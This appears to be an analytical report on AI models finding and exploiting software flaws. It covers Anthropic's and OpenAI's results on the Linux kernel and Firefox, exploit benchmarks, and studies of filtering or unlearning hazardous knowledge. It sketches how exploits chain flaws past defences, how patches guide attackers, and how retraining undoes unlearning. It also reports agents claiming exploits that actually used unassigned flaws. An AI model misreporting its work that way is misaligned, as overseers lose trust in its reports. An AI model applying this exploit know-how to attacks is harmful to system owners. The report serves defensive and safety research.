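Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, treat source code and binaries differently. SecurityWeek reported that the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code but is blocked from scanning binaries, penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the safeguards permit finding flaws in source code at every level of access but block finding them in compiled binaries, a practice it calls "more commonly used offensively". Anthropic says it allowed searching source code to help its programming customers write more secure software.

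While someone is using the model, a small detector monitors its internal activity and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. This safeguard does not remove whatever ability Opus 5 has to analyse binaries. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks. On a later help page that also covers Opus 5.5, Anthropic says all users can look for flaws in their own source code and security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

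The reasoning is sensible as a guide to who is likely to be asking, since a program's developers normally have its source and a person with only the binary is usually an outsider. But some outsiders are defenders. Lee and colleagues worked only on binaries and reported every zero-day to Microsoft, and under this rule they would have to apply for an exemption to do the same with Opus 5. The rule also gives less protection to open-source software, because an attacker can read its source as easily as its developers can.

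### More knowledge or more work

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that language models perform best on material like their training data, such as widely used open-source software. Decompiled code is less familiar, so a model might depend more on what it has learned about unusual systems. Some of that knowledge is hard to find outside security research because companies don't document every internal structure of a closed product. The best public description often comes from someone who took the product apart to look for flaws. A filter that removed exploit writeups could remove many of these descriptions too.

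However, most of the evidence suggests that analyzing binaries mainly takes more work than analyzing source code. The tools of 2016 found flaws in binaries without learning from any text. DIRTY learned to restore names and types by training on ordinary public code, which a filter aimed at exploit writeups would not remove. Microsoft's manuals contain the rules that allow overlapping COM calls. The general-purpose agents in Lee and colleagues' study became much better at confirming flaws without any new training, although the tools they received contained a good deal of the designers' knowledge of Windows.

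Lee and colleagues couldn't measure how much harder it is to find flaws in binaries than in source code, because they didn't have the source code of Windows. Researchers could measure this with open-source programs by testing a model on the same flaws in source code and in stripped binaries, then repeating the test with a model trained without exploit writeups. If the second model did worse by about the same amount on both, binaries would be harder mainly because they take more work to analyze. A much larger drop on binaries would mean that the writeups had supplied knowledge the model couldn't recover from the program.

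## From flaw to working exploit: the Linux kernel run of October 2026

Anthropic lets users of Claude Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocks them from writing exploits. This distinction makes sense only if writing an exploit takes more than finding the flaw. In October 2026, OpenAI ran a system that did both on the Linux kernel, and it reported working exploits for 948 separate flaws.

### One forbidden action at a time

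A flaw usually lets an attacker do one thing that a program should prevent, such as reading part of the kernel's memory or writing to it. Carlini and colleagues explain that neither ability is much use alone on a system with all its defences on. Linux, for example, places its code and data at a random position in memory each time it starts. An attacker who can write to any address still doesn't know what is stored there, so they need a second flaw that reveals where the code and data are. The attacker also has to know which data to change to become root, the user with full control of the machine, and change it without crashing the kernel.

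The derivation for the sixteen-byte buffer showed only that 48 bytes are written in the wrong place. An exploit developer would still have to find out what those bytes overwrite, whether any defence detects the change, and what the change makes possible. They can learn some of this from source code, a debugger and experiments. They can also learn much of it from writeups, because these record which parts of a system were useful to earlier attackers and how those attackers got past each defence.

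Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of combining well-understood building blocks. They say the techniques Mythos Preview used were already known, even where the flaws and combinations were new. If so, people have already written down much of how to build exploits, which is the strongest argument for withholding writeups.

Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits for the Linux kernel that each combined two, three or four flaws. All started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. The model also found kernel flaws that another machine could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. The FreeBSD overflow was easier to exploit because the usual protections happened not to apply to the affected function. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that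 merely make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, which they say include the random placement of memory, to remain important.

### Two models and the same Firefox flaws

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic sent 112 of its reports to Firefox's developers, and every one described a real bug. When the researchers asked the model to exploit flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of a processor register, a step towards an exploit.

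Because both models started from the same flaws, the difference between 2 and 181 successful attempts reflects only their ability to exploit flaws. The target was a test program that imitated one Firefox process without its usual sandbox, so neither model had to break out of a complete browser. Several successful attempts could exploit the same flaw, so a few easy flaws may account for many of the 181.

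Anthropic's tests on OSS-Fuzz projects show a similar split. The company grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control of the program's execution at tier 5. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes at the two lowest tiers as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no further, while Mythos Preview had a handful of crashes at tiers 3 and 4 and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

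If the two models were trained on much the same writeups, the writeups alone did not make Opus 4.6 good at developing exploits, though Mythos Preview may still have needed them.

### The exploit benchmarks of May 2026

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on three benchmarks that require a working exploit. University researchers led two. Anthropic helped develop the third, SCONE-bench, which uses smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency).

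| Benchmark | What the model receives | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch, for each of 41 flaws | Ran code of its choice through 21 flaws | None did so with the standard scaffold; one did so for 2 flaws with a private scaffold |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a proof of concept for each of 898 flaws | Exploited 157 of the assigned flaws, with two hours for each | Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 |
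| SCONE-bench | 12 smart contracts, each with a flaw to find and exploit | Exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation | The next best took about $20 million |

On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the flaws when given the patch. Only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox that V8 puts around a web page's data. The benchmark tests each exploit repeatedly, with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that depends on a fixed address fails.

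ExploitGym's main test was less realistic because the researchers switched off some of the defences. Mythos Preview gained the required access in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a route other than the assigned flaw, a problem that came up again in OpenAI's run. Counting all 226 as successes would have overstated its success on the assigned flaws by 44%.

Recall from training data is hard to rule out on the first two benchmarks because all their flaws were already public, and some had published exploits. SCONE-bench avoids this problem by using exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. But it covers only twelve contracts, and the model had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, so the result doesn't measure exploitation alone.

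The public exploits for CVE-2023-6702, a V8 flaw, worked only some of the time, but on the ExploitBench benchmark Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". The model therefore went beyond the published exploits for this flaw, though it may still have relied on what they explained about the flaw or on writeups about V8 in general.

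### From 2,308 candidates to 948 flaws

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a system that searches for flaws, exploits them and writes patches. OpenAI tested it on the latest Linux kernel, using an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. The goal was local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account becomes root. The table is based on Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

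| Stage | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picked out security-relevant code that low-privileged users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Search | Read that code for possible flaws | 2,308 candidates within 12 hours |
| Reproduction | Tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Exploitation | Tried to exploit the most promising flaws | 1,169 root exploits and 291 demonstrations of information leaks |
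| Grouping | Combined root exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so 7% is roughly 2.8 million. The agents chose this code themselves, as Mythos Preview did when it ranked files.

They reproduced 74.7% of the candidates, and many of the other 584 may also have been real. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that the model's faulty analysis accounted for only 3% of those 584, or about 18.

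The run cost $1,213,430 in API fees for using the model, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. The $1,280 doesn't include the time OpenAI's researchers spend reviewing every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending a report.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human review found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned. A test that checked only for root access would have passed them. Such errors can distort the count, because two exploits credited to different flaws may use the same one, and a harmless bug may look dangerous. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw. The figure of 948 therefore depends partly on how well that check works.

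OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards people for exploiting a Linux kernel that has extra defences and gives an ordinary user less code to attack. In 112 hours, for $32,936, the system produced 21 root exploits. The real programme had accepted 26 zero-day exploits in 2026. The system's exploits cost about $1,570 each, 23% more than in the main run. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in size and target, but it suggests that the extra defences did not make exploits much more expensive to write where the system found a usable flaw.

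### What people outside OpenAI have confirmed

Other people already knew about many of the flaws. Ten days after the run began, when OpenAI finished its analysis, developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had patches in staging, and 299 were being publicly reported and discussed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. Subtracting the 61 and the 299 from 948 leaves exactly 588, so OpenAI probably counted those 360 flaws as known and did not count the 43 as a separate known group.

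If that reading is right, others had found 38% of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished, and at most 588 of the flaws can count as zero-days, which is still far more than in any other case described here. The 38% is a higher share than Herr and colleagues found for any project, although the two figures measure different things. It suggests that many people were searching the same code at once, some of them presumably with similar models.

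OpenAI has sent the kernel's maintainers 304 findings that it rates critical, with proposed patches. International Business Times notes that independent verification is limited. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that a recent release contained "various AI fixes". He added that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". His remarks were about AI fixes in general, so they do not confirm OpenAI's total. The 61 patches show that at least those flaws were real, but not that OpenAI's exploits for them worked.

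The Firefox findings have better outside confirmation. Mozilla has patched 81 flaws found with the same model, all of which it classified as high severity, though this again confirms the flaws and not any exploits.

OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers the day after it published the Linux results. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general-purpose model, with further training for authorized vulnerability research. OpenAI rates the model's security abilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and monitors how customers use it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to CyberMaterial, OpenAI had reported 39.5% in June for the still older GPT-5.5 Cyber, so the test conditions must have changed, and the new scores can't be compared with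 earlier ones.

The special training is probably not the only reason for the improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the general-purpose model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI. The challenges cover both finding and exploiting flaws, so the results don't show which skill improved more.

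### Ten techniques that experts had not seen

OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits from the Linux run and found 10 techniques that its researchers believed were new. It showed them to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who had not seen them before either. For safety reasons, OpenAI has not published the details, so other researchers can't yet compare the techniques with earlier work.

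If the specialists are right, there were no writeups of these 10 techniques for the agents to copy, so a model can sometimes devise a technique as well as apply one. The CVE-2023-6702 exploit also suggests this. A filter that removed every description of a known technique would therefore not guarantee that a model couldn't use one.

The model may still have drawn on recorded techniques. New methods in this field usually extend old ones, as Shacham's work on reusing code already in memory did. The model could have learned from hundreds of writeups what a useful technique looks like, then found one in a part of the kernel that nobody had tried. The reported figures also don't show how many of the 166 exploits used one of the 10 new techniques. If only a few did, most of the exploits relied on known methods.

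Whether a technique is called "new" also depends on whom OpenAI asked. Intelligence agencies and companies that sell exploits keep many of their methods secret, and specialists may disagree about when a variation counts as a separate technique. The secrecy barely weakens the argument about training data, since a model is unlikely to have learned a method that no one published. The disagreement over variations matters more, because a small variation on a published technique would be weak evidence of independent invention.

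GPT-6 Cyber is also a poor model for testing whether writeups are necessary, because OpenAI gave it extra training in this subject. Mythos Preview would be no better, since it had learned from published exploit walkthroughs.

A capable model may be able to replace part of what writeups provide. The Linux kernel's source code includes most of its defences, so an agent can read how they work. It can also test an exploit repeatedly on a virtual machine and see immediately whether it has gained root access. A developer can use the same signal in training, rewarding a model for working exploits without showing it any writeups. It is unknown how far this would get a model that had never read one.

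### A patch as a disclosure

For an N-day, the developers themselves publish the most useful information when they fix the flaw. Here is how they might patch the sixteen-byte buffer.

```diff
-    if (len > 64)
+    if (len > sizeof(name))
         return;
```

The line marked with a minus is the old check, and the line marked with a plus replaces it. `sizeof(name)` is the size of the buffer, 16. Anyone comparing the lines can see that the old check accepted lengths from 17 to 64, that the new one rejects them, and that this must be what the developers wanted to fix. The patch reveals the function, the variable and the error, even if its description is only "correct length check". Linux developers have to publish such changes so that others can review and install them, and many computers keep running the old version for weeks or months afterwards.

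Carlini and colleagues tested how far a model could get from this kind of information by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory corruption flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write a root exploit for them succeeded. The two exploits the researchers describe in detail each began from a CVE number and the identifier of a code change. One needed several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

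Mythos Preview may have recalled some of this, because the flaws had been public for some time. Carlini and colleagues accept that possibility but doubt it, since the model's exploits for zero-days were about as sophisticated. Even so, the experiment doesn't show how much the result depended on the patch and how much on what the model had already learned about exploiting Linux. A patch shows where the flaw is but doesn't explain how to get past the system's other defences, so a model trained without writeups might identify the same N-day and still fail to exploit it. In 2024, GPT-4 needed the public description to exploit most of the known flaws in its test. OpenAI now expects that even models weaker than the leading ones may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws.

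A patch can also lead attackers to a flaw that is still open. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, searched public vulnerability records for fixes that later proved incomplete or could be bypassed. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that failed in this way had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026. Part of that rise may come from more people checking patches, since Yomtov counted only reported failures. Fixes for flaws that attackers were already exploiting failed about four times as often as other fixes from the same companies, which he thinks is probably because more people study them.

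This happened with Roundcube, a webmail program. In March 2026 its developers fixed a flaw that let an outsider make the server contact private addresses. They blocked links to such addresses but missed other ways of writing them, and needed further fixes in May, July and August. Each incomplete fix showed attackers both the vulnerable code and what the developers thought was wrong with it.

An attacker can give a model a new patch on the day it is released, so a machine may be at risk from that day until the patch is installed. OpenAI advises defenders to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched machine can gain root access.

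## Attempts to keep hacking knowledge out of models

The language models described so far have probably all learned from exploit writeups, because their developers trained them on much of the public web. To produce a model without this knowledge, a developer can keep those texts out of the training data (pretraining filtering) or change the trained model so that it loses the knowledge (unlearning).

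Researchers have tested both methods mainly on biology, medicine and weapons, where much of the knowledge is facts a model can't work out on its own. A model looking for a software flaw can examine the program itself, so a method that works for virology may be much less effective for hacking.

### Filters for biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter version of the filter removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents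 in the main phase of training. The milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let some through.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance in one format. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

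Anthropic tried a similar filter for texts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge or programming. They also had trouble defining what to remove. The classifier that did best on their test documents needed too much compute to run on all the data, and when they added it as a second check, the model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

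Removing whole documents is also crude, because a harmless page can contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The largest model trained with placeholders, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The effect of filtering grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but kept their knowledge of biology.

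Researchers disagree about how long a filtered model resists retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) took one of the *Deep Ignorance* models and multiplied some of its parameters by 8 while dividing others by 8, which leaves every answer the same. After 293 steps of retraining on biology questions, the filtered model answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. On questions left out of the retraining, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but that gap is uncertain because each model had only three attempts.

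O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as using toxic language. Medicine fits the first description because a model that has never read about a drug can't deduce its side effects from a biology textbook. Some exploitation techniques may fit it too, but a model can learn to notice that 64 is larger than 16 from almost any text about programming.

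### When the code is already in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information they had never learned if it was supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

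An agent searching for flaws always has the target code, either in its prompt or through its tools. But the comparison with biology isn't exact, because a program doesn't state its flaw the way an abstract states the answer to its question. A security advisory or a patch is closer to the abstract. The experiment therefore suggests that a filtered model could still use advisories and patches to work on N-days, but it doesn't show whether the model could derive a zero-day.

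In the sixteen-byte buffer example, a filtered model would still have learned C, and both numbers would be in the prompt. If the filter had also removed the definition of memory corruption, a user could supply it in two sentences. A user could not as easily supply what the model would have learned from a thousand earlier cases, which might help it choose where to look in a million lines of code. But an agent can look up old cases while it works, and attackers tried to set this up with the plug-in built from WooYun's records.

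O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little by looking up dangerous information that people can easily find online themselves. This is less reassuring for software, because an agent that reads a public writeup can also adapt the technique to a new target, test the result and try again hundreds of times, which is most of the labour in writing an exploit.

Circuit breaking also seems a poor fit for code. If a model's processing broke down whenever it read a faulty length check, it could neither exploit the flaw nor fix it, and programmers would have little use for the model.

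### Writeups, advisories, patches or code

A developer can remove papers on dangerous biological viruses from its training data and keep nearly everything its customers want. Security texts are harder to filter because they range from step-by-step exploits to ordinary programming. The table shows what increasingly broad filters would remove.

| Texts removed | What the model could still learn from | Main cost |
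|---|---|---|
| Exploit writeups | Advisories, patches, textbooks and code | Defenders lose explanations of how attacks work |
| Writeups and security advisories | Patches, textbooks and code | The model knows less about which software versions are unsafe |
| Writeups, advisories and security patches | Textbooks and the rest of the code | The model sees fewer examples of correct repairs |
| All of these and code | Prose | The model can no longer program |

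These boundaries would be hard to draw with keyword lists because some hacking terms also have ordinary meanings. In web design, `overflow` is a routine setting for text that doesn't fit its box. Programmers use "dependency injection" for a common way of connecting parts of a program, and "payload" for the contents of any network message. A guide to building an online shop could easily contain two of these terms, enough for *Deep Ignorance*'s stricter filter to remove it. A classifier could tell the meanings apart, but the developer would still have to decide whether to keep a manual that explains SQL injection to teach programmers to use query parameters.

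Token filtering would handle some of this better, because it could hide the note "fix overflow in parser" and keep the code change. But the old and new lines would still show a programmer replacing a limit of 64 with the size of the buffer, and a model that reads thousands of such changes may learn to associate fixed limits with bugs. If the filter hid those lines too, the model could not learn from them how to write safe code.

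### WMDP-Cyber and unlearning

Researchers in this area usually measure hacking knowledge with WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with question sets on biology and chemistry. The cyber questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what an intruder does after breaking in.

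Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to selected texts while preserving its response to others. For cybersecurity, they collected relevant passages from GitHub. The method reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP-Cyber from 44.0% to 28.2%, and lowered its score on a general knowledge exam by only one point. But it also unintentionally removed much of the model's introductory knowledge of computer security.

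The loss was also reversible. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki and colleagues, reported that training on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities in models treated this way. Because those examples contained none of the missing facts, the facts must still have been in the model. Filtering training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the removed material.

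Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) also tried to suppress cyber knowledge, but without changing a model's stored parameters for everyone. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, they adapted a model so that an operator can reduce the capacity of chosen internal parts for a particular user. A vetted defender might get the full model while an anonymous user gets a reduced version. They tested this mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

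Cyber knowledge was harder to suppress than biology or chemistry knowledge. Vanagas and colleagues tried 756 changes to a model, each reducing one internal part, and kept the 586 that made it at most 10% worse at predicting ordinary text. They then measured how much each change weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. A strong change had only 36% as much effect on cyber questions as on the average of biology and chemistry. They also searched for combinations of changes, but the best one for cyber exceeded the 10% limit, and the model's cyber accuracy rose by one point on questions not used in the search.

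Much of this difference came from the model's low initial accuracy on cyber questions. It answered 43.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.6% in biology and 53.4% in chemistry, so there were fewer correct answers for an intervention to remove. Vanagas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 87 questions from each subject that the model had answered correctly, matched for its confidence in the right answer. Cyber and biology no longer differed clearly, but chemistry was still much easier to suppress, and the researchers could not explain why.

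One possible reason for the remaining difficulty is that cyber knowledge overlaps with general ability. The researchers checked whether changes that hurt cyber answers did more damage in seven other school and university subjects than changes that hurt biology and chemistry answers. They found no clear difference, but they did not test programming, where overlap seems most likely. They also suppressed knowledge in a trained model instead of withholding texts, so their results are only weak evidence of how well filtering would work.

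A more basic limitation of WMDP-Cyber is that it does not measure whether a model can find a flaw. A model could correctly answer `memcpy` when asked which C function copies bytes without checking the destination, yet miss a buffer overrun when the length check is in another file. It could also fail questions about hacking tools but find the overrun by tracing lengths and buffer sizes through the code.

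Multiple-choice tests are also vulnerable to guessing tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they built stricter versions. GPT-5 did almost three times as well on CyberGym when allowed to reason at length, with the same stored knowledge. A fall in WMDP-Cyber accuracy therefore shows that a model knows fewer facts about hacking, but testing whether it can still find vulnerabilities requires giving it a program to search.

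### Holding back security papers

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports what appears to be the closest public experiment to a security filter. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, scientific papers and public code, and separated out four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The cybersecurity data consisted of research papers totaling about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general data.

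They compared ordinary filtering with a method that puts each subject's knowledge in a removable module:

1. When the model trains on cybersecurity papers, the cybersecurity module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from only half of those batches.
2. When the model trains on general data, the main part learns, usually with no module switched on.
3. After training, the operator can switch the cybersecurity module off for most users and leave it on for approved ones.

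Removing modules worked about as well as training separate filtered models. It also took far less training, because five filtered models, each trained with different subjects left in, needed five times the training of one. An unlearning method did much worse, and retraining on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect.

Incomplete labels were a bigger problem for filtering than for the modules. In one test, the researchers labelled only half the data, so a filter let the other half of the restricted texts through. On average across the restricted subjects, the filtered models still predicted restricted texts as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. Exploit writeups appear in blogs, forum posts and code comments, and in many languages, so a filter would probably miss many of them.

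However, this experiment did not test removing exploit writeups. Roland and colleagues held back academic papers, but the web pages and public code they left in may well have contained writeups. They measured how well the models predicted the missing papers and did not ask any model to find a flaw. They do warn that if a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate the two cleanly. Finding and repairing flaws in code seem to overlap in this way.

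No developer appears to have published a test of whether a large model trained without exploit writeups can find or exploit software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful texts from pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the effect. A developer may therefore have run such a test without publishing it.

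### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempt during training

In 2026, Anthropic tried to make a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, less capable of hacking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the company experimented with reducing certain cyber abilities "differentially during training", meaning more than other abilities. It also added safeguards that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk uses. Anthropic's description doesn't identify the training method, which could be removing texts, leaving out security exercises or training the model away from certain behaviour.

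Anthropic's published scores allow a rough comparison. SWE-bench Pro tests programming on real software projects, and CyberGym, described earlier, tests whether an agent can trigger known flaws.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% |

Opus 4.7 improved by 10.9 points at programming but dropped 0.7 points on CyberGym. That drop could easily be chance, since it amounts to about ten of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws. But if CyberGym scores had risen steadily with programming scores between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 78%, five points higher than it did.

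That gap is what we would expect if Anthropic's attempt had a modest effect, but two models are a weak basis for predicting a third. New models also sometimes get worse at a task by accident. Opus 4.7 fell from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, a skill Anthropic had no reason to hold back. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi's commentary on the system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), describes the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's and well behind Mythos Preview's.

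The attempt did not remove the model's ability to work with flaws. When given a short description of the flaw, Opus 4.7 still succeeded on almost three quarters of CyberGym, compared with about a fifth for the best model in the benchmark's original tests. A test without descriptions would better measure the ability to find flaws, and a test of writing exploits would show whether the attempt affected exploit writing more.

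In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model, Anthropic reports that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still far behind Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, the two Opus models performed about equally. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the scores without safeguards, because a blocked request doesn't show what a model has learned.

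### Claude Opus 5: training that Anthropic left out

With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic left out some training instead of trying to reduce an existing ability. Quartz (2026) reports that the company withheld cyber-focused training, as it had with Opus 4.8, but that the model's cyber performance improved anyway. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says the model's cyber skill probably reflects general improvement. It gives much the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

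According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. This wording suggests that it left out exercises in which a model practises attacks, which developers normally add after pretraining, though the stage isn't certain. Anthropic's description doesn't indicate that it removed writeups, advisories or exploit code from the pretraining data. Opus 5 is therefore evidence about the effect of leaving out attack practice, and the description gives no reason to think the model had read less about hacking than its sibling models.

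In Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Quartz reports, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model when Opus 5 was released. But Opus 5 produced only 4 working exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If the models were equally good at writing exploits and each success were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this later model also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

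*It was in the system card*, a post on the blog onyxdigital, says that Anthropic measured Opus 5's exploit-writing ability with the safeguards off. If so, the safeguards, which normally block exploit writing, don't explain its low score, and the model really was worse at writing exploits in these tests.

General ability may explain less of the gap than one might expect. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many tests and beats it on some, and that programming is among its largest improvements over Opus 4.8. He attributes its weakness at cyber offence partly to the training Anthropic avoided. Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5 at programming and finding flaws but falls behind at exploiting them, which would make sense if exploitation depends more on specialized practice.

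Anthropic's earlier models showed the same pattern, which suggests a competing explanation. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting the same Firefox flaws, although Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security either. A large gap in exploitation ability can therefore appear between two models without a deliberate attempt to hold one back. Mythos 5 may also differ from Opus 5 in size and many other ways. The Mythos 5 system card does not help separate these causes, because Anthropic reports there only that the model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at exploit development and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

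Anthropic could test this by training a copy of Opus 5 on the missing exercises. If the copy then wrote as many exploits as Mythos 5, lack of practice would explain the gap. Measuring the value of writeups would still require repeating pretraining without them.

### What a filter could still achieve

Filtering could help even if it didn't make attacks impossible. A model without exploit writeups might need more attempts, more computing time or a more expert user, and each of these requirements would deter some attackers. The effect would probably be largest for exploitation, which depends on precise, thinly documented facts like those that filters have successfully removed in medicine.

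Filtering would also make it easier to monitor a model that people use through a company's servers. If users had to paste an exploitation technique into the prompt because the model had never learned it, the company could more easily detect what they were doing. This is a reason to combine filtering with other safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for biology.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run such a model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it not to refuse requests. The developer can't recall the copies. The operator of the attack system that Google found on an exposed server used models this way. A filter is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after release. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

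Removable modules could reduce the harm to legitimate users. A company could pretrain one model, keep the security module for vetted researchers and publish the rest. Roland and colleagues have tested this only in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the separation would remain after the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

### Lost defences and easy relearning

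Defenders use the same knowledge as attackers. When Firefox's developers patched flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI had found with their models, somebody had to judge how serious each one was. Knowing how attackers have exploited similar flaws helps with that judgement and with checking that a repair covers every route to the flaw. Zephyr-7B's loss of introductory security knowledge suggests that imprecise removal could hurt ordinary programmers too. Their coding assistants would be more likely to write code with an injection flaw and less likely to flag it.

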